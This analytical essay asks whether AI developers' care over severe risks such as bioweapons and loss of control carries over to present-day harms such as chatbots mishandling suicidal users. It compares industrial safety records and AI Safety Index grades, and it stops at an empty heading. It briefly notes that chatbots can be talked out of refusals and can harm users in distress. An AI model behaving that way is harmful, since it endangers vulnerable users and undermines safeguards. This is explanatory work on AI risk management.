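# How risk management carries over between kinds of risk inside AI companies

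## What it means for safety practice to carry over

Carry-over is the extent to which concern or good practice around one kind of risk improves how a company handles another. AI companies have to manage risks of very different sizes. A chatbot can encourage a teenager to hurt himself, produce a sexualised image of a real person or give away private details. A more capable system might also help someone make a biological weapon, or act in ways its developer cannot stop. Several companies say they are deeply worried about weapons and loss of control, and they have built tests, thresholds and review procedures for those risks. If carry-over is strong, a company that takes great care over weapons will probably take care over teenagers too, and carelessness about one is a reason to suspect carelessness about the other. If it is weak, outsiders have to check each risk separately.

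The tests that developers run before releasing a model show why the question is open. Their tests for biological weapons are elaborate. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods: automated question sets; red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of the model; and human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to the model with a control group without it. One question set, VCT, contains 322 scenarios that PhD-level virologists wrote to test practical knowledge of virology lab work.

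Much less is public about how companies handle users who are thinking about suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) reviewed the published material of six large developers for *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. All except the Chinese company DeepSeek had some public policy on self-harm, but the developers were far less consistent in explaining clearly how they detect a user in crisis, how they respond and how they judge success. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the release of a language model, is unusually frank in listing suicide and self-harm as only partially evaluated. A general benchmark touched on the subject, and the developers withheld the results of their own manual tests because they could not guarantee that those tests measured the right thing. Frances (2026), a psychiatrist, complains that safety testing of chatbots has mostly been either reactive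 or generic.

So a company may know in some detail how far its model would help a bioterrorist but know little about how the same model answers a person in crisis. Some of this gap may be in what companies publish rather than in what they know. Saltz and Leibowicz note that companies keep their internal red-teaming private, so it would be wrong to conclude that large developers run no suicide tests.

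### How the risks differ

Present-day harm is harm that deployed AI systems do now, such as encouraging self-harm or breaching someone's privacy. Severe risk, which many authors call catastrophic risk, is the risk of mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control over AI systems. Companies tend to cover the two in separate documents. Trust and safety teams write and enforce a content policy, which sets out what the system may produce and what users may do with it. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches one. The documents overlap somewhat, since content policies can forbid help with weapons and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a minority of safety frameworks cover discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

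Frequency is the most obvious difference. Saltz and Leibowicz say that up to one in eight American adolescents turn to chatbots for mental health support, so a large developer must have users in distress every day. That ought to give it plenty of feedback, but little of it becomes public. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) searched incident records for conversations in which an AI system encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. After removing duplicates and composite stories, it found one case for 2024 and three for 2025. These counts shouldn't be read as true totals, because most of the matching entries concerned physical harm or the lawsuits that followed, and a conversation that went badly but led to neither leaves no trace outside the company's logs.

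No one's logs contain a comparable stream of cases for severe risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI developers instead mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger protective measures, and use capability as a proxy for risk. Older safety-critical industries state acceptable risk as a combination of severity and likelihood. Under American aviation guidance, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Ziosi and colleagues think that using capability as a proxy works poorly for risks that model performance alone does not reveal, such as those to fundamental rights.

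The case of a suicidal user seems similar. A virology test measures what a model can do, but chatbots have long been able to harm someone in crisis, so the risk depends on how the chatbot behaves with that person throughout the conversation. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, 2026) reports that when the company Mpathic tested six major models, the leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers to prompts about suicide but struggled when the signs were subtle or built up over a long conversation.

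The victims differ too, and so does the pressure on the company. A chatbot that mishandles a crisis harms its own user, whose family can sue, while a weapon made with AI help would mostly kill people who had never used the product. Several teams share responsibility for the user in crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz describe three layers of work: model developers train the responses, product teams design what the user sees, and trust and safety staff check how well reviewers and automated systems apply the rules. Decisions about severe risk tend to be made higher up. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), a proposal for bringing established risk management into AI companies, leaves the major decisions to senior management, with risk experts as advisers.

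The drawbacks of prevention also differ between risks. Weapons safeguards mainly require expensive testing, delay launches and annoy some biologists, since users who never ask about pathogens lose nothing when the model refuses to discuss them. Protecting a suicidal user may mean steering the person away from a conversation that the product team would like to prolong. Saltz and Leibowicz name two company goals that can conflict with the user's safety, keeping the conversation going and being liked.

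### Whether "AI safety" covers all of it

Researchers disagree about whether one field should deal with such different problems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest answer, which they call the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They say many researchers would agree if asked, but often work from a narrower Catastrophic Conception, which reserves the term "AI safety" mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems and treats bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

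Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against limiting AI safety to catastrophic risk. They point out that central safety techniques, such as training a model on human preferences, are not specific to catastrophe, and that a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is the text its developers trained it on. They also argue that a field that chooses projects by how much harm they prevent should prevent more harm than one that excludes some harms from the start. A narrow definition, they add, lets developers talk about safety while resisting regulation of the harm their products already do. Some worry that a broader definition would take priority away from work on catastrophe, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that this work would keep its priority wherever that was warranted. One of their conclusions is that AI companies should not have separate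 "ethics" and "safety" teams.

The argument from shared causes doesn't fully support that recommendation, because two bad outputs may have the same cause and need different remedies. A model can simply refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, but when a user mentions suicide, a flat refusal may itself do harm, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out, because it abandons the person when they need help. Putting a virologist and a clinician on a merged team may well help, but it wouldn't give either of them the other's judgement.

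In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on safety science, the study of accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They object to treating catastrophe as a separate subject, arguing that talk of AI as a disaster in itself draws attention away from how risk arises when technical components, people and incentives interact in real organisations. But they also hold that everyday misbehaviour and large-scale crises call for much the same organisational discipline, which is close to a claim that good practice carries over.

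### Four things that might carry over

"Good practice" is too broad a term for testing that claim. It covers leaders' concern, staff habits, procedures and technical tools, and any of these could spread from one risk to another without the rest.

Leaders' concern about risk sets what *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* calls the "tone at the top", which reaches everyone in the company. But that concern may not cover every risk. A chief executive who worries about engineered pandemics may find a flattering chatbot trivial by comparison. Attention can also be uneven among severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for its risk models, the accounts of how a harm would come about. The developer had identified critical steps in malicious-use scenarios but described loss-of-control scenarios as speculative and hard to specify.

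Staff habits seem the most likely part of safety practice to carry over, since someone who can report a problem without fear will presumably report any problem, whether it concerns pathogens or privacy. But the organisation may not act on the report. Kroll and colleagues describe how the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds. The bank responded by changing the assumptions of its risk model, and it collapsed about two and a half years later. Engineers also warned repeatedly before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Kroll and colleagues think that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive.

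A launch gate, a test or review that a model must pass before release, is one way to make that agreement. Large technology platforms already enforce strict gates against a different risk, outages. Under a discipline called site reliability engineering, a company decides how much downtime it will tolerate and delays new features once a service exceeds that limit. Executives can usually override the rule, but the process is deliberately burdensome and requires a written review. Kroll and colleagues attribute the method's success to leaders committing in advance to a reputation for reliability. The example is evidence against easy carry-over, because these firms know how to enforce a gate and did so where it protects the business. Where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect the commitment to come only from outside, for instance from regulation.

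The engineering behind technical tools carries over more easily than knowledge about the risks. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, and a company that has built one to catch questions about nerve agents can build another for self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz list a self-harm classifier at Anthropic that triggers a crisis banner. But someone has to decide what the classifier should look for. Clinicians listen for indirect signs, such as feeling like a burden on others, and most AI systems have no access to a person's history of suicide attempts, the strongest predictor of suicide. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for chatbots, was therefore designed with practising clinicians and suicide-prevention experts, and was restricted to suicidal thoughts so that it could be specific.

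Following the sociologist Susan Silbey, Kroll and colleagues object to engineers who treat safety culture like an operating system that can be installed. A safety culture grows out of an organisation's history, incentives and distribution of power. It makes certain actions legitimate, such as a junior pilot overruling a senior one, but people still have to take them. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had limited effect when colleagues saw the dissent as a formality. So when a company copies its weapons team's checklist into trust and safety, the authority to stop a launch, which made the checklist effective, does not carry over unless leaders extend it.

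### Two hypotheses, and what would count as evidence

One hypothesis is that a culture of caution improves how a company manages every kind of risk, because cautious leaders hire cautious people, who look for trouble wherever they work. If so, companies should rank in roughly the same order on every risk, a change of leadership should raise or lower all the risks together, and a poor record on small harms should be a warning about large ones.

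The rival hypothesis is that competence is specific to each risk, because it depends on particular experts, data and incentives. If so, companies should rank differently on different risks. A company should get better at handling self-harm after it hires clinicians or is sued, and starting a biosecurity programme should make little difference to how well it handles distressed users. Researchers studying the chemical industry have tested a similar question, whether skill at preventing minor injuries carries over to preventing explosions. Both hypotheses could be partly right, since the habit of reporting problems may carry over between risks even if clinical knowledge does not.

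Some evidence suggests that safety practice can be specific to one kind of harm, even among present-day harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models, on a scale from 0 to 3, for how much detail they gave on seven kinds of social impact. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, was covered most consistently, while reporting on bias and environmental costs had declined. In ten interviews with developers, one participant said that sensitive content gets intensive evaluation, while bias is "not a priority right now" in the current political climate. The participant added that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are legally required. Ten interviews is a small sample, but this account fits the scores and suggests that the care developers take over each harm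 depends on their incentives.

Even if companies' rankings did match across kinds of risk, the cause would be unclear. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic leads five of six domains and xAI gets a failing grade. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), which tested how chatbots respond to a suicidal crisis over several turns of conversation, put models from Anthropic and OpenAI in its safest tier and xAI's Grok 4.3 in the most harmful one, along with the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. A shared culture of prudence would produce that pattern, but so would money or fear of lawsuits. Within a single index, a halo effect would also produce it, because raters who form a good impression on one point tend to give higher scores on others.

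The pattern also depends on what is measured. Reuel and colleagues give Google an average score of 1.30 and Meta 1.18, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. These scores measure disclosure, including disclosure about matters such as energy use and the working conditions of content moderators, so they do not contradict the suicide test. But they make it hard to call a company simply good or bad at handling present-day harm.

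Better evidence that work on one risk had improved the handling of another would be that the improvements came in the right order and that we could trace how the practice spread. For example, a company might set up a pre-release review for weapons risks and later add its self-harm tests to the same review, with the same people authorized to stop the release. Practices could also spread in the other direction, if trust and safety staff who had spent years watching users evade filters taught the weapons team what to expect. But if both kinds of testing improve within weeks of a lawsuit, the lawsuit is more likely to be the cause than either team's influence on the other.

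## Chemical plants and mines: do few small accidents mean few large ones?

People in heavy industry have debated for decades whether caution carries over from one kind of risk to another, and they have accident records to test the idea. Engineers distinguish personal safety, which means preventing routine injuries such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from the plant itself. If caution carries over between the two, a plant where workers rarely get hurt should also rarely have explosions. The oil company BP interpreted its own figures this way until there was an explosion at one of its refineries.

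### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that makes high-octane ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. According to the final report of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates such accidents, liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top of the tower, and the pressure opened relief valves that discharged it into a drum with a vent stack open to the air. In a statement on its findings, the Board (2007) calculated that about 7,600 gallons came out of the stack in just under two minutes. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors and injured more than 170 other people. The contractors were working in and around temporary trailers,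 which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries, and the Board concluded that this misled BP about process safety. At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. The Baker Panel (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries and left the cause of the explosion to other investigators. It found that BP had focused on personal safety and significantly improved it, then mistook the lower injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable too. BP tracked some figures relevant to the risk of a major accident, but apparently did not understand or accept what they meant. The panel also found that people at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice.

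Injury rates could improve while the plant deteriorated because process safety depends largely on how equipment is designed, inspected and maintained, and neglecting this may hurt nobody for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had set targets to cut budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Even a large process failure may barely affect injury statistics. Four months after the explosion, another fire at Texas City did a reported $30 million of damage but caused only one minor injury, according to the board's *Positive Material Verification* (2006).

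Managers also had little reason to look beyond the injury figures. BP judged the site largely on financial results and personal safety, and managers increased its performance bonuses even though three workers had died there in 2004. The federal workplace safety regulator likewise concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates, which in the Board's view reduced its attention to rarer catastrophic accidents.

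BP's injury figures may also have been too low. The site acknowledged in its 2005 safety plan that it was not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences", and workers said in a culture survey that they felt blamed when they got hurt. Missing reports may therefore explain part of the contrast between BP's two kinds of safety. They probably don't explain all of it, because the Baker Panel interviewed staff and surveyed the workforce at the five refineries and still judged BP's system for personal safety relatively effective.

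Some small events did give warning of the explosion, but they were leaks and overfilled towers, which injury statistics don't count. The same drum and stack had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three were not in any BP database, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. In more than three quarters of the startups over the previous five years, the liquid in the tower had risen above the gauge's range.

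The Baker Panel made ten recommendations. It told BP to build a management system specifically for process safety, to make sure that executives as well as operators knew enough about the subject, and to hold managers accountable for it. It also told BP to measure process safety separately, using both lagging indicators, such as leaks that have already happened, and leading indicators, such as whether staff finish equipment inspections on time. The panel wanted an independent monitor to report to the company's board on progress for at least five years. It evidently did not expect BP's success with personal safety to carry over to process safety by itself.

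The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2025 review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, credits the industry with following some of this advice. In 2010 the industry released a standard set of process safety indicators, with two tiers suitable for public reporting and two for use inside individual plants. One of the Board's 26 recommendations was still open in 2025, because the federal regulator had not required companies to review how budget cuts, staff changes and reorganisations might affect process safety.

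### Injury records and chemical accidents

Texas City is a single refinery, and investigators studied it because it exploded. No panel investigates plants that have equally low injury rates but no explosion. Finding out whether plants with low injury rates also tend to have fewer major accidents requires comparing many plants, including those that had no major accident.

Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) did this for the American chemical industry in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data*. One of them, Isadore Rosenthal, also sat on the Baker Panel. They describe two camps of practitioners whose views closely match the two hypotheses about AI companies, though neither camp seemed to have any data. Some believed in "synergies of excellence", meaning that a common culture of prudent management prevents both injuries and disasters. Others thought that firms attend to what they measure, so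 a focus on injuries can make them complacent about major hazards.

American law required plants that held large amounts of certain toxic or flammable substances to report recent accidents to the environmental regulator, while the workplace safety regulator separately collected injury records. Elliott and colleagues matched names and addresses across the two databases for 1996 to 2000, which gave them 1,086 facilities. They counted two kinds of major accident. At 95 facilities, a chemical accident injured somebody. Only 53 facilities had a more serious accident, meaning one that caused a death, an evacuation, an order for people nearby to stay indoors, environmental damage, or at least $100,000 of property damage.

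At first, the results seem to count against the idea of a common culture. The 53 facilities with serious accidents had 2.62 routine injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year, 24 percent fewer than the 3.46 at the rest. For the 95 facilities where an accident had injured someone, the difference was only 2 percent.

But plants with more hazardous chemicals also tended to have fewer routine injuries, so it would be wrong to conclude that preventing falls causes explosions. Poultry processors, for instance, had many injuries but comparatively little on site that could cause a disaster, while petrochemical plants had fewer injuries but more hazardous chemicals. Elliott and colleagues measured this hazard by dividing the largest quantity of each regulated chemical stored at a plant by its legal reporting threshold, taking the base-2 logarithm, and adding up the results. A plant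 with one regulated chemical, stored at four times its threshold, would score 2. The correlation between this score and the injury rate was −0.437, so comparing plants by injury rate alone is partly comparing them by how hazardous their chemicals are.

Elliott and colleagues then estimated how the odds of a major accident varied with the injury rate among plants with similar hazard scores, allowing the relationship to take almost any shape. The relationship was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, either for accidents with injuries (p = 0.14) or for the more serious outcomes (p = 0.091). The more serious outcomes also showed no consistent trend.

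This is weak evidence that no link exists, because 53 cases are too few to detect a moderate one. Suppose the half of the plants with more injuries had one and a half times the risk of a serious accident. The 53 would then split about 32 to 21, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in six. The hazard score is also a rough measure, since it is based on what a plant stores, not how the plant uses it.

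The one hint of a connection in the data is that plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year seemed to have a higher risk of chemical accidents that hurt people. Elliott and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they looked at food processors and chemical manufacturers separately, but it was far from statistically significant in either group. If the pattern is real, a very high injury rate is a warning about major accidents, but a low rate offers little reassurance. Elliott and colleagues found limited support for the claim that low injury rates are necessary for a low risk of major accidents, and no support for the claim that they are sufficient.

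They also suggest why a company might manage one risk well and neglect the other. Fewer injuries soon reduce what a firm pays in workers' compensation, but the savings from preventing an explosion are uncertain and may take years to appear.

### Heinrich's triangle in the mines

The belief that small accidents predict large ones owes much to Herbert Heinrich, who studied about 50,000 workplace incidents around 1930. He proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 near misses, a ratio that safety managers draw as a triangle with the major injury at the top. His followers also assumed that events at every level have similar causes, so that removing the causes of near misses would also prevent deaths. Nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original data are no longer available. Critics such as Fred Manuele have argued that many deaths happen without warning from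 smaller incidents.

Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested part of the theory using federal records on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They tested whether a mine with more incidents in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. There were 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, compared with 53 serious cases in the chemical study.

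The records also include near misses, because the law requires mines to report certain dangerous events even when nobody gets hurt, including unplanned roof falls, explosions of dust or gas, and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes after discovery. For each kind of incident, Yorio and Moore estimated an odds ratio, the factor by which one additional incident multiplied the odds of a death the following year. They did this first for each kind alone, then for all four together with an adjustment for hours worked at the mine.

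| One additional incident of this kind | Odds ratio, alone | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted workdays | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The adjustment matters this much because a mine with more workers will usually have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. Without it, one disabling injury seems to multiply the odds of a death by nearly seven, but with it the odds rise by 37 percent. The two middle categories, which contain most of the ordinary injuries, no longer have a detectable link with deaths. A single near miss raises the odds by only 2 percent, though a mine can have many of them.

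Near misses look more important when the comparison uses rates, which also account for hours worked. In the year before a death, mines had 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours of work, almost seven times the rate of 0.18 in years that no death followed. The rate of injuries that led to missed workdays was only about twice as high before a death.

Yorio and Moore also grouped mines by the total number of workdays lost to injuries. Mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death the next year, after adjustment for hours, compared with mines that lost none. The odds rose with the number of days lost, which looks much more like Heinrich's triangle. However, they chose the boundaries between groups after trying several and seeing where the risk changed, which tends to make a pattern look neater than it is. They conclude that no fixed ratio exists and that the triangle's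 shape depends on how one defines severity.

### Whether the causes are shared

Near misses hurt nobody, yet they predict deaths, while most ordinary injuries do not. Yorio and Moore suggest this is because the near misses had more in common with fatal accidents. About 75 percent of them were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face, and many could have been fatal if someone had been standing underneath. A worker who strains his back lifting a crate, by contrast, would not usually have died even with worse luck. On this view, small events predict large ones when the two share causes, and how minor the small event was matters less.

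Yorio and Moore call the explanation speculative and did not test it. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) uses the same data and lists the ten most frequent causes at each level of severity, which allows a rough check. The table gives percentages for some of these causes. A dash means the cause was outside the top ten at that level.

| Cause | Deaths | Disabling injuries | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Near misses |
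|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered haulage (vehicles, conveyors) | 28.9 | 14.9 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Machinery | 18.8 | 23.9 | 11.3 | – |
| Roof and face falls | 14.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 74.2 |
| Slips and falls | 9.8 | 3.0 | 24.7 | – |
| Handling materials | – | 46.3 | 33.7 | – |

The explanation fits the injury data reasonably well. Haulage and machinery account for almost half of the deaths and nearly two fifths of the disabling injuries, but only about a fifth of the injuries that caused missed workdays. Handling materials is the largest cause of both kinds of injury but isn't among the ten main causes of death. This would help to explain why disabling injuries predicted deaths better than lesser injuries did, although almost half of the disabling injuries came from handling materials, which seldom causes deaths.

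Near misses fit less well. Roof and face falls made up about 74 percent of them but only about 15 percent of deaths, so most of the deaths that near misses helped to predict must have happened in some other way. Near misses may have helped to predict them partly because a roof fall shows that a mine is underground. Sand and gravel operations made up 46 percent of Yorio and Moore's sample, and an open gravel pit has no roof. Their models adjusted for a mine's size but not its type. If underground work is more dangerous in general, near misses would predict deaths even if roof falls never killed anyone. Elliott and colleagues had the same difficulty with poultry plants and refineries, but in their data the differences between plants could hide a link rather than exaggerate one.

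For the same reason, the mining results don't show that a mine will have fewer deaths if it reduces its near misses, though Yorio and Moore sometimes imply this. To show it, researchers would want to follow the same mine before and after it improved, or at least compare mines of the same type.

The earlier research that Yorio and Moore review is divided. Wright and van der Schaaf found consistent causes across minor and severe events on British railways, while Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal accidents had distinct causes. The later work on mines does little to settle the matter because it comes from largely the same researchers. *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) used records from 2006 to 2017, which overlap with the earlier data by seven years. It concluded that past events may help to anticipate future ones.

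Even so, shared causes explain the evidence better than either a general culture of caution or complete separation between risks. At Texas City, the injury rate was a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, but earlier incidents involving the same drum and overfilled tower were direct warnings. Across the chemical industry, Elliott and colleagues counted every kind of routine injury, most of which probably had nothing to do with how chemicals escape, and found no clear relationship.

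### Applying this to AI companies

By the same reasoning, some everyday failures of an AI system should be better evidence of severe risk than others. If users can easily talk a chatbot out of refusing to write abuse about a celebrity, the same trick may well get it to answer questions about nerve agents, since its developer probably trained both refusals in much the same way. That failure resembles a roof fall that happens to hit nobody. A clumsy answer to someone in distress is a serious failure in itself, but it is little evidence of whether the model can help make a weapon.

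The shared cause could also lie in the organisation. When a manager waives a failed self-harm test to meet a launch date, outsiders learn something about the biosecurity tests too if the same manager can waive them, but much less if a separate committee controls them. So to judge what a present-day harm implies about severe risk, one has to know how the harm came about, which can't be learned from the number of complaints or lawsuits.

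Nobody could currently repeat the mining study on AI companies. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, compared with more than 27,000 mines, and none of those models has yet caused mass casualties, so a study could not test whether smaller incidents predict disasters. The two industrial studies didn't really measure catastrophe either. Moore and colleagues note that 87 percent of the mining deaths were single deaths, and only about three of the 1,086 chemical facilities had an accident that killed anyone. What these studies show about moderately severe accidents may not hold for an explosion like the one at Texas City, let alone an engineered pandemic.

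Records of small events are also a problem. A mine operator cannot decide that a roof fall doesn't count, but few bad conversations with a chatbot seem to reach the public record, as the tiny counts of suicide cases suggest. A company with few known incidents may therefore be careful, or its employees may be afraid to report incidents, as they were at Texas City. A comparison would also have to adjust for use, as Yorio and Moore adjusted for hours worked, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will produce more bad conversations than a small competitor even if it is safer.

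AI systems also change faster than mines. The mining study assumes that a mine's record in one year is informative about the same mine in the next, which is reasonable when the rock and most of the machinery stay in place. A developer may replace its model several times in a year, and the new model may fail in ways the old one never did. Some users will also look for those failures on purpose, and mining records are no guide to that problem.

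## Nine AI developers graded on present harms and severe risks

There are too few leading AI companies for a study like the one on mines, but experts can grade each company on both kinds of risk, and we can then check whether the two sets of grades are correlated. The closest example is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. A panel of seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six domains.

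The institute's staff first gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a questionnaire they sent to the companies. Each reviewer then gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise. Reviewers decided for themselves how much to weight each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

### What "Current Harms" covers

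Current Harms, the domain closest to present-day harm, has nine indicators. Four are sets of public benchmarks that test models for qualities such as fairness, honesty and resistance to misuse. Another three cover whether a company watermarks its models' output, protects users' data, and stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (further training). The last two, which the institute added in 2026, cover how a company has responded to major safety incidents and how it governs military use of its AI.

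Little of this domain concerns content policy. No indicator covers what a company forbids, how consistently its staff enforce the rules, or what its chatbot should do when a user is in crisis. One benchmark, HELM AIR, comes fairly close because its designers aligned it with regulations and company policies. Otherwise, weak content policy affects the grade mainly when it leads to an incident that reaches the news or the courts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the domain probably understates the extent of harm, and lists self-harm, wrongful deaths and AI-associated psychosis among the harms that standard benchmarks miss.

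The domain also includes matters largely unrelated to how a chatbot treats its users. For example, reviewers criticised Anthropic's military work, which could lower the company's grade however well Claude responds to a distressed teenager. Protection against fine-tuning also matters for severe risk, since someone who can remove a model's safeguards can remove its refusals to help with weapons.

Two other domains deal mostly with severe risk. The Safety Frameworks grade is based on a company's published framework for identifying, measuring, reducing and governing such risks. The Existential Safety grade is based on a company's preparedness for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, including its strategy for controlling them and its technical research.

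### How closely the grades agree

| Company | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Six of the nine companies failed Existential Safety, so those grades are of little use for comparison. The same six received grades from F to C- for Current Harms, so a company's failure in one domain is a poor predictor of its grade in the other.

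The grades for Safety Frameworks are more varied than those for Current Harms. The institute uses the American grade-point scale, on which a B- is worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C 2.0, a C- 1.7, a D 1.0, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The nine companies average 1.28 for Current Harms and 1.23 for Safety Frameworks. Multiplying each company's deviations from the two averages and adding up the products gives 5.28. Dividing that by the square root of 7.36 × 7.76, the sums of the squared deviations in the two domains, gives a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no linear relationship.

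Most of this correlation comes from the gap between the top three companies and the other six, so it is weaker evidence for a common culture of caution than it looks. Among those six, the correlation is only 0.12. Excluding Mistral, which failed both domains, lowers it to −0.20.

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out in December and covered eight companies, not including Mistral. The same calculation gives a correlation of 0.48 for all eight, and −0.58 for the five outside the top three. These negative figures show that the overall correlation depends heavily on the top three companies. They rest on only five companies, so they are not evidence that care over one risk makes a company careless about the other.

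If a common culture drove both grades, we would also expect them to rise and fall together. Between December and July, only Anthropic and Alibaba moved in the same direction in both domains, and both companies improved. Meta rose from D+ to C- for its safety framework but fell from D+ to D- for current harms. The other five companies changed in only one domain. But seven months is a short time for a culture to change, and some of the movement may come from the two new indicators or from changes to the panel.

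### Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba

In July, Meta, Z.ai and Alibaba were the only companies above average in one domain and below average in the other. Reviewers praised the threat modelling in Meta's framework (its account of how serious harm could occur) but found it inadequate on chemical and biological risks. Meta's record on children's safety contributed heavily to its low grade for current harms.

The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks, though the reviewers gave them some credit for signing general safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Both got a C- for current harms, which is higher than the grades of Meta and xAI, which do have frameworks. Alibaba's models did better on benchmarks than the reviewers expected. Chinese regulation may also have helped. The Future of Life Institute noted in the December edition that binding rules on labelling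 AI content and reporting incidents gave Chinese companies a stronger baseline on some indicators.

These cases fit the idea that companies become competent at managing the risks they face specific pressure to manage. A company can label its output because a law requires it without thinking harder about loss of control, and it can write a detailed threat model without improving how it treats children. However, a C- isn't a good grade, and a company may do more about severe risk than it publishes.

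### Why the correlation may mislead

Nine companies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If we treated them as a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.06 to 0.93. They aren't a random sample, because the institute chose them mainly for having highly capable models and partly to represent three continents. The letter grades are also coarse, so slightly different reviewer averages can produce the same letter.

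Disclosure is a bigger problem. The five companies that answered the institute's questionnaire in 2026 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) took the top five places overall. The five that answered in 2025, which included xAI but not Meta, also took the top five places. By July, Meta had answered and risen from sixth to fourth, while xAI had not answered and had fallen from fourth to seventh. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, but that alone is unlikely to have moved companies so far. More likely, reviewers find more good practice when companies answer, or companies with good practice to report are more willing to answer.

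The grades for Information Sharing, another of the six domains, also support this. They have a correlation of 0.79 with Current Harms and 0.93 with Safety Frameworks, while the correlation between Current Harms and Safety Frameworks is 0.70. Adjusting for Information Sharing lowers that last correlation to about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine companies, so differences in openness could explain the whole pattern. A common culture is still possible, since a company that takes safety seriously might be more open for that reason, but we can't tell from the Index which came first.

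A halo effect could also raise the correlation. Outsiders can't check for one because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't say who graded which domain. Large companies may do better in both domains because they can afford more staff to run tests and write documents, although that wouldn't explain why Meta did worse than Z.ai on current harms.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute that publishes the Index has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several prominent panel members share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute says it wants the Index to put "reputational pressure" on companies. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies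 that publish their models' weights, as Mistral does, and leave customers to add their own controls. The objection has some force for the fine-tuning indicator, because a developer has little control over a model once anyone can download and retrain it, but it does less to explain why Mistral has no safety framework.

### Weakened promises to pause

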